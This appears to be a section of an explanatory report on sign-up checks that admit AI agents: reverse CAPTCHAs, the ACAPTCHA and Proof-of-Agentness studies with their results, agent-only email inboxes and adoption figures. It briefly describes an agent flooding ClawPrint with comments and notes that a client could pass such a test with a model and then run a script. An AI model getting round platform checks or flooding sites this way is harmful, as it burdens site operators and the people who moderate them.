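Browser Use, which makes one of the agents in the CAPTCHA study by Ousat and colleagues, tried a sign-up that admitted agents and discouraged people. Secilmis explains in *Prove You Are a Robot* that the sign-up presented a maths problem with the numbers in a randomly chosen language and the text full of stray symbols and odd capitals. The agent had to answer before the challenge expired. In one example, it had to work out how far a bird flies between two approaching trains. People could still register in the ordinary way.

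By August 2026 the company had retired the test. In a notice on the post, it tells users to create an API key and give it to their agent, so a person again opens the account. Agents with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay through a protocol called x402 instead. The company doesn't explain the change in the notice, so the notice is weak evidence that the test failed.

Other developers have built reverse CAPTCHAs, and Moltbook added one in February 2026. In *ACAPTCHA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that many of these tests ask for calculations that a ten-line script can do. They propose defining an agent by three abilities: taking actions, reasoning about language, and remembering information from one step to the next. A visitor scores 1 for each ability it can use within a time limit and 0 for each it can't. An agent scores 1 on all three, while a script scores 0 on at least one. A person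 has all three abilities but is too slow, so scores 0 on each.

The visitor must follow a described scenario through several web pages in the right order, using information from earlier pages. The researchers report that preliminary trials with agents support the design, but they simulated human speed instead of testing people. The time limit may also exclude agents that need a new screenshot after every click, as many in the Village do.

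Xu and Li's later Proof-of-Agentness paper no longer tries to exclude people by speed and focuses on telling models apart from simple scripts. They reason that a CAPTCHA requires some attention from a person, and a similar test could require some computation from a model. A script that sends thousands of junk requests normally doesn't have to spend either.

For each test, a program chooses a set of facts, writes them into a long report and adds a question. Because it knows the facts, it can work out the answer directly, while the visitor has to understand the report. Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models and two scripts:

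| Visitor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Eight language models | 85% to 100%, average 96.5% |
| Script that matched nearby words | 21% |
| Script that looked for simple relations | 4% |

The models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, and a test used 1,647 tokens (the units of text that models process) on average. The gap between the models and the scripts is large, but the researchers wrote both scripts, and nobody with a reason to beat the test has tried. A site would also have to limit attempts, since a script that is right 21% of the time has about a 69% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries.

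The researchers also tested whether a site could recognise agents without asking them anything. They recorded 720 visits to a shopping site by people, scripts and agents, and trained four classifiers on 40 features of the visits. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy and recognised every human visit, but the test set had only 24 human visits, from four people. All the errors confused scripts with agents, which the method was meant to tell apart.

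An honest fundraising agent and a malicious one would probably both pass such a test easily. CAPTCHAs delayed Mythos 5 considerably, but a reading question would hardly have slowed it. Xu and Li acknowledge that the test doesn't keep out malicious agents, and that a client could use a model to pass it and a script for everything afterwards. They suggest that a site weigh how often it tests clients against how much it lets them do after each pass.

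A single test at registration would not have prevented the flood of comments on ClawPrint. A test before every comment would have used about 308 million tokens for Opus's 187,270 comments, but Sage would have paid for them, not the agent. With either approach, ClawPrint would still have had no one to complain to.

### Mailboxes for agents

AgentMail sells email inboxes for agents and partners with Browser Use. Aujla claims in *How To Give Your Browser Use Agent an Email Inbox Using AgentMail* that every session on Browser Use's cloud service now automatically gets its own inbox. The agent can receive confirmation codes and links there without a person's help, and the inbox disappears when the session ends.

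The company advertises this as access to "the entire web", but its evidence is one picture of a sign-up still in progress. An inbox doesn't help an agent pass phone or identity checks, and some sites may reject the email address, as Codeberg rejected Field Notes Studio's.

Platforms could once reasonably assume that a person had opened the mailbox and would read it. With these inboxes, software can both request the verification code and receive it. Once the inbox is gone, the platform can't warn anyone about the account, and the agent can't use the inbox to reset a lost password. Such an inbox would suit a short test better than a weeks-long fundraiser.

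Such an inbox would have helped an honest agent blocked only by the confirmation email. It would also have saved Mythos 5 a long search for a mailbox before it registered on PyPI. The agent.email service, by contrast, keeps a person involved.

### How widely sites use these designs

Few of these designs have public figures for use, and most of the available figures come from the companies themselves.

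| Design | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moltbook's claim | About 205,000 claimed agents in April, by the site's own count |
| Cloudflare and Stripe | Open beta from April; no usage figures found |
| Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare checks signatures; one of the six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested signed its requests |
| Browser Use's reverse CAPTCHA | Retired by August |
| ACAPTCHA and Proof-of-Agentness | Research prototypes |
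| AgentMail inboxes | Every Browser Use cloud session, according to AgentMail |

Google's involvement could spread Web Bot Auth quickly. Zhen and Hamilton write that Google's fraud protection covers more than 7 million sites, though those sites don't necessarily accept signed agents.

The companies that have made the most progress on sign-ups for agents either sell services to developers, who may send agents as paying customers, or run sites for agents. Reddit, Discord and LinkedIn, where the Village's agents tried to find people, depend on users believing that other members are human. They so have less to gain from a sign-up for agents, even if its designers can show who is responsible for each agent.
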